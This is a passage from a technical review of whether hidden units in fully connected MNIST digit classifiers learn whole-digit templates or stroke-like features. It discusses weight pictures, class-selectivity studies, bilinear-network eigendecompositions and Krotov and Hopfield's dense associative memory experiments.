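3Blue1Brown concludes that the network can't draw digits. The weight pictures are better evidence for this than the noise image, since the weights of a network with templates would look like digits. 3Blue1Brown also warns that the network will have trouble with digits that are the wrong size or off-centre. This doesn't show whether the network learned templates or strokes, because a stroke detector tied to one position would fail on a shifted digit just as a template would.

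### Fifty hidden units and longer training

An older edition of scikit-learn's *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST* trains a network with 50 hidden units for ten passes through the 60,000 training images. The network classifies 98.7% of the training images and 97.0% of the test images correctly. The current edition uses a quicker example, which trains a network with 40 hidden units for eight passes through 30% of the images. That network classifies 95.3% of the remaining images correctly.

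Both editions show the first 16 units in the order the program stores them, all on one grey scale. Nobody chose these units for their appearance, so they are a fairer sample than hand-picked units would be. The text doesn't classify them as strokes, templates or anything else. It says that longer training would give the weights "a much smoother spatial appearance", and that weights without structure may belong to units the network didn't use.

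Leftover starting weights could explain the remark about smoothness in the scikit-learn example. They make up a larger share of a picture early in training, so a picture from a short run can look more random than one from the finished network. But the example doesn't measure smoothness or show the longer run. Smoothness is also a different property from spread, since a blurred 3 and a short bar can be equally smooth.

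### Hidden units that respond to one class

A weight picture can suggest that a unit responds to one digit, but the unit's activity on labelled examples is more direct evidence. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, counted single-class units in networks with one hidden layer. They call these units local codes, where "local" means tied to one class, not to a small region of an image.

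Their inputs were artificial 500-bit patterns, not digits. The standard set had ten classes of 50 patterns each. All patterns in a class shared a block of 50 ones, and about a third of the remaining bits were ones in random positions. A unit counted as a local code only if its activities for the patterns in one class were all higher than its activities for every other pattern, or all lower, with a gap of more than 0.05.

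Usually between 0 and 10% of the hidden units qualified as local codes, meaning units that single out one class. Most of the networks had to produce a 50-bit code for each class. When Gale and colleagues gave each class its own output instead, as digit networks do, the number of local codes fell drastically. It also fell when they switched off random bits in the block of input bits that members of a class share, and reached zero when about 40% of those bits were off. Handwritten 3s vary in shape and position, so they probably have no large block of pixels that is always inked. Both results suggest that single-class units should be rare in an ordinary digit network, though this extrapolates from artificial data.

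Heavy dropout, which switches off a large share of randomly chosen units at each training step, had the opposite effect. The average number of local codes was 18 without dropout, 16 when dropout switched off 20% of the hidden units, and 74 when it switched off 90%. Gale and colleagues suggest that duplicate single-class units help a network cope with this disruption. The number of such units therefore depends on the training method as well as the network.

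The selectivity index of Morcos and colleagues is less strict because it compares averages. Suppose a unit's activity ranges from 0.4 to 0.9 for 3s, with a mean of 0.7, and from 0 to 0.5 for other digits, with a mean of 0.1. The index is (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.7 + 0.1) = 0.75, which is high. Gale and colleagues would not count the unit, because some other digits activate it more than the weakest 3s do.

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units matter more than others. In an MNIST network with 128 units in each hidden layer, they set each unit's activity to zero in turn and measured how much the error on test images rose. The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095, where 1 means the two always rise together. The network contained many highly selective units, but removing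 one often made little difference. High selectivity is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on a unit as its detector for a class.

Removing single units is a limited test, because if two units do the same job, removing either one may do little harm. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) adds that removal can test only whether selectivity matters in a trained network, not whether the network needed to learn it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training objective to raise or lower selectivity. According to the summary of their results in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), lowering selectivity did little harm to accuracy and sometimes improved it, while raising selectivity did significant harm.

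Selectivity can also change during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) tracked a large network trained on photographs and found that selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the images, then fell rapidly in the earlier layers. Both this study and Leavitt and Morcos's used convolutional networks, so their results don't show how many single-class units a fully connected digit network will have.

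### Deeper units and the inputs that excite them

Units beyond the first hidden layer have no weight pictures of their own. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, proposed searching for the image that excites a unit most:

x* = arg max h(x), with |x| = ρ

Here h(x) is the unit's weighted sum plus its bias for image x, and ρ is a fixed length. The search starts with random pixels, changes them in the direction that raises h, and rescales the image to the average length of a digit after every step. For a first-layer unit, the search reproduces the weight picture, up to a scale factor. Erhan and colleagues named the method activation maximisation.

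At the time of this work, researchers often trained deep networks one layer at a time without labels, then adjusted them using labels. The MNIST pictures come from two networks that had completed only the first stage. One is a deep belief network, in which each layer learns a statistical model of the layer below. The other learns to restore randomly damaged images. Both were trained on 2.5 million artificially distorted digits.

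Erhan and colleagues say that the first-layer weights of networks trained on digits often look like stroke detectors. They found more complicated pictures in the third layer, some of them like pseudo-digits. This fits the idea that strokes combine into digits, but the networks had not been trained to classify digits. Hinton's lecture *An example of RBM learning* shows a similar result for a network trained without labels on 2s. Its weight pictures are fairly global at first, then most become fairly local, and one unit ends up detecting the top of a 2. Local units can therefore form in a fully connected network, but these examples don't show that training with labels produces them. Erhan and colleagues report similar observations after supervised training but don't show the pictures.

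Their comparison of methods is also a warning about whole digits. They examined the same second-layer units of the deep belief network in three ways:

- Activation maximisation produced images that looked like parts of digits.
- Fixing a unit in its active state, letting the network generate images and averaging them produced something like a digit, or two digits on top of each other.
- Adding up first-layer pictures according to their connections to the unit showed only parts of the features that activation maximisation found.

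The same unit can look like a part detector or a template, depending on the method used to visualize it. Erhan and colleagues suggest that "part detector" may be the more accurate description, because the generated images also reflect all the other units involved. They had no objective measure for choosing between the methods.

The search usually reached much the same image for a unit from nine random starting points, and most of these images excited their own unit more than others. But they were not possible digits, because the search could give pixels values outside the range from 0 to 1. Restricting the values gave worse results. On larger patches of photographs, the search no longer settled on a single image.

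Later researchers mostly applied the method to convolutional networks. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) added constraints to the search because earlier images were hard to recognise. The constraints make the images clearer, but some of that clarity comes from the constraints rather than the unit. Morcos and colleagues raise the broader concern that finding the best input for a single unit may be misleading if highly selective units are no more important than others.

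### How many units people have looked at

Whole-digit templates are well established at the outputs of linear classifiers. In networks trained with labels, the pictures of hidden units suggest distributed features, and few show clean strokes or convincing whole digits. But that judgement rests largely on the 26 first-layer units in the ml4a and 3Blue1Brown networks, whose makers describe the units in phrases such as "half loops" and "almost random". Neither source repeats the count after retraining from new starting weights.

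The scikit-learn figure shows the weights of 16 of the network's 50 hidden units. Even if none of the 16 looked like a stroke, the other units could include several stroke detectors. If 7 of the 50 units were clean stroke detectors, a random sample of 16 would still miss all 7 about 5% of the time.

None of these sources measures how far the weights spread, and researchers have not agreed on a measure or on a cut-off between local and global. Two people could reasonably disagree about whether the same half loop is a large stroke or a small part of a digit.

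## Exact decomposition of the weights in bilinear networks

A weight picture shows only one hidden unit, and in a ReLU network the weights that matter for an image depend on which units the image activates. A bilinear network multiplies pairs of weighted sums instead of applying an activation function. Researchers can therefore work out exactly, from the weights alone, how the pixels determine the score for each digit.

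### Multiplying two weighted sums

A hidden unit in a bilinear layer computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies one by the other. For the whole layer, this is

h = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

where each unit has one row of weights in W and one in V, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The layer is a simplified gated linear unit, a common component of language models, in which one of the two sums first passes through an activation function. The network is still fully connected, because both sums cover the whole image.

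Multiplying out the two sums gives products of pairs of pixels. After the output weights have combined the hidden units, the logit for one class is

xᵀQx = Σᵢ Σⱼ Qᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼ

Q is a table with a row and a column for every pixel, and each entry is the weight on the product of two pixels. Since xᵢxⱼ = xⱼxᵢ, averaging each entry with its mirror image across the diagonal changes no score and makes Q symmetric. A standard theorem then turns the logit into a sum of squares:

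xᵀQx = λ₁(u₁·x)² + λ₂(u₂·x)² + …

Each u is an eigenvector, a list of pixel weights that can be displayed as an image. The eigenvectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Each λ is an eigenvalue, a number that determines whether its eigenvector raises or lowers the score, and how strongly.

Take an image of two pixels and a single hidden unit, with weights (3, −1) in W and (1, −3) in V. If its output weight is 1, the score is

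(3x₁ − x₂)(x₁ − 3x₂) = 3x₁² − 10x₁x₂ + 3x₂²

so Q = [[3, −5], [−5, 3]]. Its eigenvectors are (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 8, and (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue −2. The same score is therefore 4(x₁ − x₂)² − (x₁ + x₂)².

| Image | First eigenvector adds | Second eigenvector adds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | −4 | −4 |

A picture of the first eigenvector has one bright pixel and one dark pixel. Ink on either pixel alone adds 4, but ink on both adds nothing because the two overlaps cancel before squaring. Reversing every sign gives (−1, 1)/√2, which produces the same squared overlaps, so the choice of which pixel appears bright is arbitrary. Ink on a dark region lowers the unit's sum in an ordinary weight picture, but in an eigenvector picture only the eigenvalue shows whether a pattern counts for or against the digit.

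### Whole digits and parts of digits

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) applied this method to MNIST networks in a workshop paper, *Weight-based Decomposition*. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) extended the work in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, a longer paper for ICLR 2025. Their networks have a linear layer that compresses the pixels into a shorter list of numbers (300 in the workshop paper), then a bilinear layer and a linear output layer. Because the first layer has no activation function, every eigenvector can be translated back into pixel weights exactly.

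In the workshop paper, the leading positive eigenvectors for 0, 2, 3 and 6 resemble the whole digit, while those for 4 and 5 emphasise parts of it. This result is influenced by how Pearce and colleagues ranked the eigenvectors. They used average contribution to the score, which they note favours complete-looking digits because these overlap with more of the ink. In the longer paper, which ranks eigenvectors by eigenvalue, the first eigenvector for 2 matches only the bottom of the digit, and the one that matches a whole 6 comes second.

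The eigenvectors for 5 in the longer paper look most like stroke detectors. The first two positive ones respond to the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and Pearce and colleagues compare them to Gabor filters, striped patches that respond to lines in one orientation. The next two respond to the bottom part of the digit. The negative eigenvectors are harder to interpret, but they generally respond to shapes that a 5 lacks, such as an upward curve at the top right.

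These negative eigenvectors can determine the classification. One badly drawn 5 produced about equal positive contributions for 5, 6 and 8. The network classified it correctly because the negative eigenvectors lowered the score for 5 much less than the scores for 6 and 8.

An eigenvector for one digit can also respond most strongly to a different digit. In the workshop paper, the three images that most activate the first positive eigenvector for 1 are all 4s. The first negative eigenvector for 1 responds to horizontal lines across the middle of the image, so it probably cancels most of the score that a 4 gains from the positive eigenvector.

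The pictures are also weak evidence of class selectivity, because each eigenvector is computed from the score for one digit and so belongs to a class by construction, like each weight picture of a linear classifier. Pearce and colleagues therefore also decomposed the layer without choosing a class first. The most important combination of outputs separates digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal line, mainly 5. The next most important combination separates digits by the orientation of their top stroke. These features matter for several classes, although a single digit such as 5 or 6 sometimes dominates them.

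Only a few eigenvectors per digit have much influence. In the workshop paper, keeping just ten per digit, counting those with positive and negative eigenvalues together, reduced accuracy by less than 1%. The network's accuracy therefore comes almost entirely from 100 eigenvectors, each of which can be viewed as a picture, and their eigenvalues.

The leading eigenvectors also change little when training starts from different random weights. Pearce and colleagues compared separate runs of networks of equal size and found that the top eigenvectors had a cosine similarity between 0.8 and 0.9, averaged over the digits. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

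Network size makes more of a difference. The workshop paper compared networks that compress the image to 30 numbers with one that compresses it to 300. The closest matches for the top eigenvectors had similarities of only 0.5 to 0.6, although the pictures for the digit 3 still looked alike.

### Input noise and stray pixels

The training method strongly affects these pictures. Pearce and colleagues trained networks with different amounts of random noise added to the pixels, and the networks trained with more noise had more digit-like top eigenvectors. Networks trained without added noise put large weights on stray pixels near the edge of the image, where few digits have ink. Both results fit the earlier point that independent noise in each pixel makes the best weights follow the signal more closely.

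Most of the published pictures come from networks trained with noise, which accounts for some of their resemblance to digits. In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues added noise before every layer, and accuracy on held-out images rose from 98.05% to 98.34%. Adding weight decay as well removed more of the fine speckle and brought accuracy back to about its original level. Networks that recognise digits about equally well can therefore have noticeably different pictures.

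The longer paper also estimates how many pixels an eigenvector effectively uses:

(Σ|uᵢ|)² / Σuᵢ²

This measure gives 25 for 25 equal weights and zeros elsewhere. Noise makes the eigenvectors sparser by this measure, which, like the inverse participation ratio, does not depend on the positions of the weights. The paper's main text says that noise lowers the number of important eigenvectors, but its appendix reports that noise raises it and weight decay lowers it.

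Other kinds of disturbance worked less well. Turning random pixels fully black or white reduced accuracy and made the pictures harder to interpret. Noise in smooth patches did not remove the stray edge weights. Dropout had little effect on the pictures, even when it switched off more than half of the units.

Shifting the training digits by up to about seven pixels in each direction made similar patterns appear in several eigenvectors at different positions. LeCun and colleagues had predicted this kind of duplication.

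### The same architecture trained on clothing

Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST, but its ten classes are types of clothing. In both papers, the top eigenvectors for these images concentrate on small regions, such as the gap between trouser legs or the neck and sleeves of a shirt. Pearce and colleagues describe them as local edge detectors. They work because their response to an image is squared. Fabric on only one side of an edge gives a large square, while fabric on both sides cancels out.

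These networks are also fully connected, so they must have learned from the images which pixels to rely on most. One likely reason for the difference from MNIST is that shirts, coats and pullovers fill much the same central area, so the useful information is at their edges. A digit, by contrast, is a thin line whose whole path helps to identify it.

The workshop paper's clothing networks had twice as much weight decay as its digit networks, so the images were not the only difference between them. The weight decay is unlikely to explain the local detectors, because the longer paper reports that it mainly reduces the number of important eigenvectors and has little effect on their shape.

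### Recovering a hidden target image

Pictures from a digit classifier can't be checked against a known answer, so Pearce and colleagues also used a task with a known rule. The task comes from a public challenge in which researchers had to work out how a network labels MNIST images. The correct label is True if an image is very similar to one particular picture of a 1 or to that picture's negative (one minus each grey level). Otherwise it is False.

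Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on this task and decomposed the True score minus the False score. One eigenvalue was large and positive, and the others were close to zero. Its eigenvector showed the hidden 1, and they found it sufficient for the task. Stronger regularisation during training removed the eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues, which seemed to fit chance features of the training images.

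The rule suits the method unusually well because the rule compares whole images and treats an image and its negative alike, much as a squared weighted sum does. Success here shows that the method can find a template when the task requires one, but a network that classifies ten digits might not contain any templates.

The test also used a new network, because the method doesn't work on the convolutional network in the original challenge. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges EIS VII*, had already found the rule in that network. According to Pearce and colleagues, finding it required a combination of methods, as well as the original images and a hint about what to look for.

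### Masks that do not look like the digit

If an eigenvector for the digit 3 influences the network's answers, adding a pattern built from it to other images should make the network classify them as 3s. Pearce and colleagues tested this by adding fixed patterns, called masks, to every test image. They calculated the masks from the weights without running the network.

Adding the eigenvector itself would affect other digits as well, because eigenvectors for different digits overlap. Suppose two of them are proportional to (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) on three pixels. Adding (1, 1, 0) to an image raises the first weighted sum by 2, but it also raises the second by 1. The mask (2/3, 1/3, −1/3) avoids this:

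- first sum: 2/3 + 1/3 = 1
- second sum: 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

The pseudoinverse is a matrix calculation that finds such masks for a set of eigenvectors at once. Each mask raises one weighted sum by 1 and leaves the others in the set unchanged. In the example, this weakens the shared pixel and puts a negative value on a pixel that the first eigenvector doesn't use. Pearce and colleagues applied the calculation to ten leading positive eigenvectors. Because it has to correct for so many overlaps, the mask for 3 no longer looks like a 3, although its eigenvector does. This is another case where the weights that detect a signal differ from the signal itself.

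The masks reduced accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and the network classified more of the images as 3s. This happened even in a network trained with noise. In a network trained without noise, a mask limited to edge pixels that are inked in fewer than 1% of images was also effective.

These results confirm that the eigenvectors affect the network's answer. They also show that a pattern can raise the score for 3 without looking like a 3 to a person. The masks don't show whether the network uses whole digits or strokes, because the same calculation would work for either.

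### Deeper bilinear networks

With two bilinear layers, the score depends on products of four pixel values. The workshop paper analyses such a network by decomposing the second layer and then tracing each of its eigenvectors back through the first. With 300 eigenvectors per layer, this produces a branching tree with 300 × 300 = 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors for each digit. Typically, one positive and one negative second-layer eigenvector stand out for each digit.

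For 6, the prominent positive eigenvector depends on sharp lines that are specific to a 6, while the negative one responds to vaguer 6-like shapes. Pearce and colleagues suggest that this helps the network reject images that only roughly look like a 6. Such images would activate the negative eigenvector, which lowers their score, without activating the positive one enough to make up for it.

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, avoid the growing tree by looking for the directions within each layer that matter to the network as a whole. Their main network has three bilinear layers and is about 85% accurate on SVHN, a collection of digits from photographs. When its layers are analysed separately, each seems to use between 83 and 229 directions, but the new method finds between 2 and 13. Removing about 70% of the directions didn't lower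 accuracy.

In this network's first set of weights, too, some patterns look like rough digits and others are local edge detectors. The first positive eigenvector for a digit is often a typical example of that digit, and the second is often its most prominent stroke. One negative pattern for 5 is a stroke that would close the top and turn the 5 into a 9.

The pictures for individual digits are less exact than those from a single bilinear layer because they leave out some interactions. Dooms and colleagues traced the final eigenvectors back to the pixels as if the first two bilinear layers were linear. They did this because they found that interactions with a constant input, which act like ordinary weighted sums, make up about 90% of the size of those layers.

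On SVHN, multiplication raised accuracy from 23% for a linear model to 83.8% for one bilinear layer. House numbers may be lighter or darker than their background, and swapping light and dark reverses the contrast that a template depends on. A squared sum can respond equally to both versions, which may explain part of the improvement. ReLU networks with one to four layers were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points more accurate than bilinear networks of the same depth.

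### Eigenvectors and hidden units

A network's hidden units can't be identified from the eigenvectors, because different units can produce the same ones. In the two-pixel example, one unit with weights (3, −1) and (1, −3) produces two eigenvectors, and neither has the same weights as the unit. Two units that compute the squares of x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂, with output weights of 4 and −1, would give the same scores and the same eigenvectors. In a real network, Q adds up contributions from every hidden unit, so a digit-like eigenvector might come from hundreds of units whose own weights show no recognizable pattern.

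Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, require their measure to have this independence from individual units. The measure compares two bilinear networks through their weights and equals 1 only if the networks compute the same function, up to a positive scale factor. The result is the same whether a calculation takes place in one unit or is spread over many. This is useful for comparing networks, but it means that the measure, by design, does not show whether hidden units learn whole-digit templates or local strokes.

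The mathematics also requires the eigenvectors to be at right angles, whether or not the features the network uses are. Suppose a score consists of two squared stroke detectors that share a pixel:

(x₁ + x₂)² + (x₂ + x₃)² = ½(x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃)² + ½(x₁ − x₃)²

The right-hand side is the eigenvector version. Its leading eigenvector, proportional to (1, 2, 1), covers all three pixels, although each detector on the left covers only two. Overlapping strokes can merge into a larger shape in the same way, so an eigenvector that resembles a whole 3 doesn't rule out that the network detects parts of 3s.

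A single eigenvector can also contain separate features. Pearce and colleagues expect that if every digit occupied only one quarter of its image, an eigenvector would probably combine features from all four quarters. It would look global even though each image activated only one part of it.

The same network thus has several exact decompositions, and exactness alone doesn't determine which is best. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a decomposition by its complexity as well as its faithfulness to the network. By that standard, the two stroke detectors in the example might be a better description than the eigenvectors, since they use fewer non-zero weights.

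### Approximating a ReLU network

The exact method doesn't apply to the ReLU networks in the earlier weight pictures, because no single table Q describes them exactly. Their effective weights change from one region of possible images to another, as *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) also notes.

In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) instead trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer on MNIST and found the quadratic function that most closely approximated its outputs. They could then decompose this function into eigenvectors. It explained more than 95% of the variation in the network's outputs on artificial images with the same averages and covariances as the MNIST classes, but the result may be different for real digits.

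Belrose and Rigg show how the top eigenvector for one randomly chosen class, the digit 3, changed during a very long training run. It began as noise and looked most like a 3 between about 4,000 and 16,000 training steps. Later it developed visual artefacts as the network began to overfit. How an eigenvector from such a network looks can therefore depend on when training stopped.

They also fitted a linear function to the ReLU network and removed from the test images the ten directions this function uses. People could still read the digits, but the network's accuracy fell nearly to chance. Removing only four directions brought it below 50%. The linear fit had therefore found information that the ReLU network relies on. Like the quadratic fit, though, it describes the network's outputs, which many different sets of hidden units could produce.

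Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, added an activation function back to one of the bilinear layer's two weighted sums and calculated eigenvectors from the weights as before. The most important eigenvectors had cosine similarities of at least 0.95 with those of a bilinear network. However, they designed their function to preserve the bilinear structure, so this is weak evidence that hidden units in an ordinary ReLU network learn the same features.

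## Experiments that change the activation function

A hidden unit is more likely to become a template if its activation function is much steeper than ReLU. In *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (2016), Krotov and Hopfield trained a series of digit networks with increasingly steep activation functions. They examined the hidden units themselves, which the eigenvectors of a bilinear network don't show.

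### From stored patterns to hidden units

An associative memory is a network that stores patterns and completes a partial or damaged one. In Hopfield's classical model of 1982, each of N units has the value +1 or −1, and the stored patterns are called memories. Every state σ of the network has an energy, a number that is low when the state resembles a memory. The network changes one unit at a time in whichever direction lowers the energy. Krotov and Hopfield's dense associative memory uses the energy

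E = −Σ F(ξ·σ)

where the sum runs over the memories ξ, and ξ·σ is the overlap between a memory and the current state. F is a rectified power: F(z) = zⁿ if z is positive, and 0 otherwise. The classical model has n = 2 and no cut-off at zero.

For digits, the state consists of 784 pixels and ten label units, so each memory has 784 pixel weights and ten label weights. The pixels keep the grey levels of the image, rescaled from −1 to 1. All ten label units start "off". The network updates each once, and the label with the highest value is the answer.

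This single update does the same calculation as a network with one hidden layer. Let v be the list of pixel values. For each memory, let s = ξ·v be its weighted sum over the pixels and ξ_α its weight on the label for class α. Every label starts at −ε, for a small number ε.

1. Switching label α from −ε to +ε changes the memory's overlap by 2εξ_α.
2. Because this change is small, F changes by about 2εξ_α F′(s), where F′ is the slope (the derivative) of F.
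3. Adding up these changes over all memories and dividing by 2ε gives the total input to the label. A squashing function g, here tanh, turns it into the label's new value:

c_α = g(Σ ξ_α F′(ξ·v))

This is a fully connected network with one hidden unit per memory. A memory's pixel weights are the unit's incoming weights, its label weights are the outgoing ones, and the activation function is f = F′. The two calculations become identical as ε approaches zero. Krotov and Hopfield argue that they are close in most practical cases, because the pixels contribute far more to the overlap than the labels do.

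The slope of z² is 2z, so n = 2 corresponds to ReLU, apart from a factor of 2 that the outgoing weights can absorb. With n = 3 the activation function is the square of ReLU, and with n = 30 it is the 29th power. Krotov and Hopfield assign n = 1 to the sigmoid and tanh, which level off for large inputs. They expect activation functions to have similar properties if they grow in the same way for large inputs. If that is right, older sigmoid networks are even further from the high powers than ReLU networks are, but the digit experiments start at n = 2 and so don't test this.

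### Why a high power favours one unit

Suppose two memories overlap with an image by 0.9 and 0.8, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. With n = 2, they contribute 0.81 and 0.64 to the size of the energy. The closer memory counts only 1.27 times as much as the other, so two memories at 0.8 outweigh one at 0.9. With n = 30, the contributions are about 0.042 and 0.0012, and the closer memory counts 34 times as much.

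Krotov and Hopfield therefore expect a network with a large n to keep all the information about a digit in one memory, while a network with a small n can spread it across several. They call the change from shared features to whole-digit prototypes the feature-to-prototype transition.

A high power also increases the number of patterns that the network can store, but this doesn't seem to be what causes the transition. Krotov and Hopfield estimate how many random patterns a network can store without errors:

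K ≈ N^(n−1) / (2 (2n−3)!! ln N)

Here (2n−3)!! is the product of the odd numbers up to 2n−3. For N = 784, the formula gives about 59 patterns with n = 2 and about 15,000 with n = 3. Krotov and Hopfield's digit networks have 2,000 memories, so with n = 3 each memory could be a separate pattern, but the units of that network still don't look like digits. The comparison is only rough, because real digits resemble each other much more than random patterns do. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026), an overview of these models, similarly stresses that changing F changes the kind of calculation as well as the capacity.

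### Four networks with 2,000 hidden units

Krotov and Hopfield trained their networks on all 60,000 MNIST training images, starting from random weights and making 3,000 passes. The table gives the test errors of the four networks whose hidden units they show, and the ratio between the activities of two hidden units with overlaps of 0.9 and 0.8. This ratio is a little smaller than the ratio of energies because the activation function has the power n − 1 rather than n.

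| n | Activation function | Activity at 0.9 ÷ activity at 0.8 | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ReLU | 1.1 | 1.51% |
| 3 | ReLU squared | 1.3 | 1.44% |
| 20 | ReLU to the 19th power | 9.4 | 1.61% |
| 30 | ReLU to the 29th power | 30 | 1.80% |

The steepest network misclassified 180 of the 10,000 test images and the ReLU network misclassified 151, so it would be hard to tell from accuracy alone that the networks work differently.

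Krotov and Hopfield show pictures of the weights of 25 randomly selected units from each network. With n = 2 or 3, each unit shows a pattern that doesn't look like a digit but might help to recognise several. With n = 20, many show recognisable digits surrounded by a margin of weights close to zero, which allows for lines of different thickness. With n = 30, most show a whole digit or a large part of one, though a few still don't resemble any digit.

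Krotov and Hopfield also counted how many classes each unit supports. By the end of training, most outgoing weights were close to +1 or −1, so they counted a unit as supporting a class if its weight to that class was above 0.99. At small n, most units support three to five classes, while at n = 30, more than 40% support exactly one. This is a large shift towards templates, but up to 60% of the units at n = 30 support several classes or none.

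For each test image, Krotov and Hopfield also found the unit that contributed most to the decision, then counted the other units that contributed more than 90% as much. Many images have many such units when n is small, but at n = 30, more than 8,000 of the 10,000 test images have none.

Part of this second result follows directly from the activation function. When outgoing weights are equal, a ReLU unit reaches 90% of the largest contribution if its weighted sum is within 10% of the largest sum. With the 29th power, the sum has to be within about 0.4%, so the same weights would put far fewer units above the 90% cut-off at n = 30. Krotov and Hopfield report that the result doesn't depend on the 90% cut-off, but changing the cut-off doesn't remove this effect. Many smaller contributions can also add up to more than the largest one. The votes and the weight pictures are better evidence of what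 the units learned.

By these measures, an ordinary ReLU network uses features that several classes share rather than templates. This agrees with pictures of the weights in ordinary digit networks. But the votes don't distinguish distributed features from stroke detectors, because both can support several digits. Krotov and Hopfield didn't measure how far the weights spread over the image, so their evidence against templates is stronger than their evidence against local units.

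### Other unusual settings

The network with n = 2 has the same activation function as an ordinary ReLU network, but Krotov and Hopfield trained it differently.

These experiments clip every weight to the range from −1 to +1. Without this limit, a unit might be fairly specialised, with an outgoing weight of 3 for one digit and 0.5 for two others. With the limit, all three weights might end up near 1, so the unit would contribute about equally to all three digits. The limit may therefore raise the number of classes per unit. It also prevents a unit from relying on a few very large pixel weights, so it probably favours weights that spread over more of the image.

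Krotov and Hopfield's networks with small and large n differ in their training objective as well as their activation function. Each output runs from −1 to 1 and has a target of −1 or +1, so its error is between 0 and 2. The objective raises this error to the power 2m, with m between 2 and 4 for small n and about 30 for n = 20 and n = 30. With m = 30, an error of 1.1 adds about 304 to the objective and an error of 0.9 adds about 0.002, so training concentrates almost entirely on outputs on the wrong side of zero. With m = 2, the same errors add 1.46 and 0.66, so outputs already on the correct side still matter. Krotov and Hopfield also set the steepness of the output function g differently for the two groups.

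Krotov and Hopfield tried cross-entropy with softmax outputs, the usual objective for classifiers, but report only that the results were worse. They didn't test weight decay or dropout, which are both common in practice. In experiments by Gale and colleagues, heavy dropout greatly increased the number of single-class units, so a ReLU network trained with it might contain more specialised units than Krotov and Hopfield's did.

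The hidden units also have no biases, and blank pixels have the value −1, so light or dark borders in the weight pictures may simply act as a bias.

### Images that the networks draw

A second paper by Krotov and Hopfield, *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs* (2017), provides evidence that templates affect how the network responds to new images. They started with random noise and repeatedly changed the pixels to increase the network's confidence in a chosen digit. With n = 2 or 3, this produced speckle that the network classified as a digit but no person would recognise as one. With n = 20 or 30, it produced plausible handwritten digits.

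The difference makes sense if the steep networks contain templates. Each step changes the image in the direction of a weighted sum of the hidden units' weight pictures. If one unit dominates and its picture looks like a 3, every step makes the image more like that 3, whereas the pictures of hundreds of contributing units can add up to speckle. 3Blue1Brown's network, which confidently classified noise as a 5, behaved much like the networks with a low power.

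Krotov and Hopfield also altered real test images just enough to change the network's answer. With n = 2 or 3, a little speckle changed the answer. With n = 30, the altered image looked like two digits merged, or like the original digit with a faint second digit on top. The network with n = 30, which had learned templates, still correctly classified 97% of the images altered to fool the networks with low n, which used shared features. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* cautions that this robustness is a property of the particular model and doesn't necessarily extend to other networks with steep activation functions.

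According to the 2017 paper, training constructs the templates rather than simply copying them from single images. With 60,000 training images and 2,000 units, there are 30 images per unit, so most units would have to represent many images.

### Templates as mixtures of training images

Boukacem, Leary and colleagues (2023), in *A Waddington landscape for prototype learning in generalized Hopfield networks*, measured how many training images go into each memory. They trained smaller versions of these networks, with 100 hidden units and only 200 training digits, 20 from each class. Every training step adds multiples of training images to a unit's weights, so the weights can end up as a weighted sum of those images:

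M = α₁ × image 1 + α₂ × image 2 + … + α₂₀₀ × image 200

There are fewer images than pixels, so the coefficients α normally have only one solution, and standard linear algebra finds it.

At n = 3, each memory mixes many digits from different classes, with small positive and negative coefficients. Boukacem and colleagues point out that this explains why such units look disordered. The mixtures aren't random, though. As n increases, similar digits such as 7 and 9 often have large positive or negative coefficients in units that support the digit 4. At high n, a memory may consist of a few images from a single class.

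Averaged over all memories, the largest coefficient stays very small up to a certain value of n and then rises sharply. The number of images needed to reconstruct a memory falls to only a few.

Boukacem and colleagues kept the other settings fixed while they varied n and the temperature, a number that divides each weighted sum before the network raises it to a power. The transition still appeared, so it doesn't depend on a change of training objective like the one in Krotov and Hopfield's comparison. Near the top of the temperature range, there is an intermediate stage at which reconstructing a memory takes about 50 to 100 images, so the power alone doesn't determine whether a unit is a template.

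These networks have only two training images per hidden unit, so they can come much closer to copying individual images than a network trained on all of MNIST. The result shows clearly what the memories consist of, but the templates in a full-sized network may average many more images.

### How templates form during training

Templates in these networks develop as units that start out alike become different, not by joining strokes together. In the training run that Boukacem and colleagues describe for n = 30, all 100 units first become nearly identical and look like a 1. By about the 900th pass through the training images, they look like a mixture of digits, typically 1 and 9. Some units then return to looking like a 1, while others become a mixture of 4, 7 and 9, which later splits again. The units that end up as 3s and those that end up as 5s are identical until about pass 1,800.

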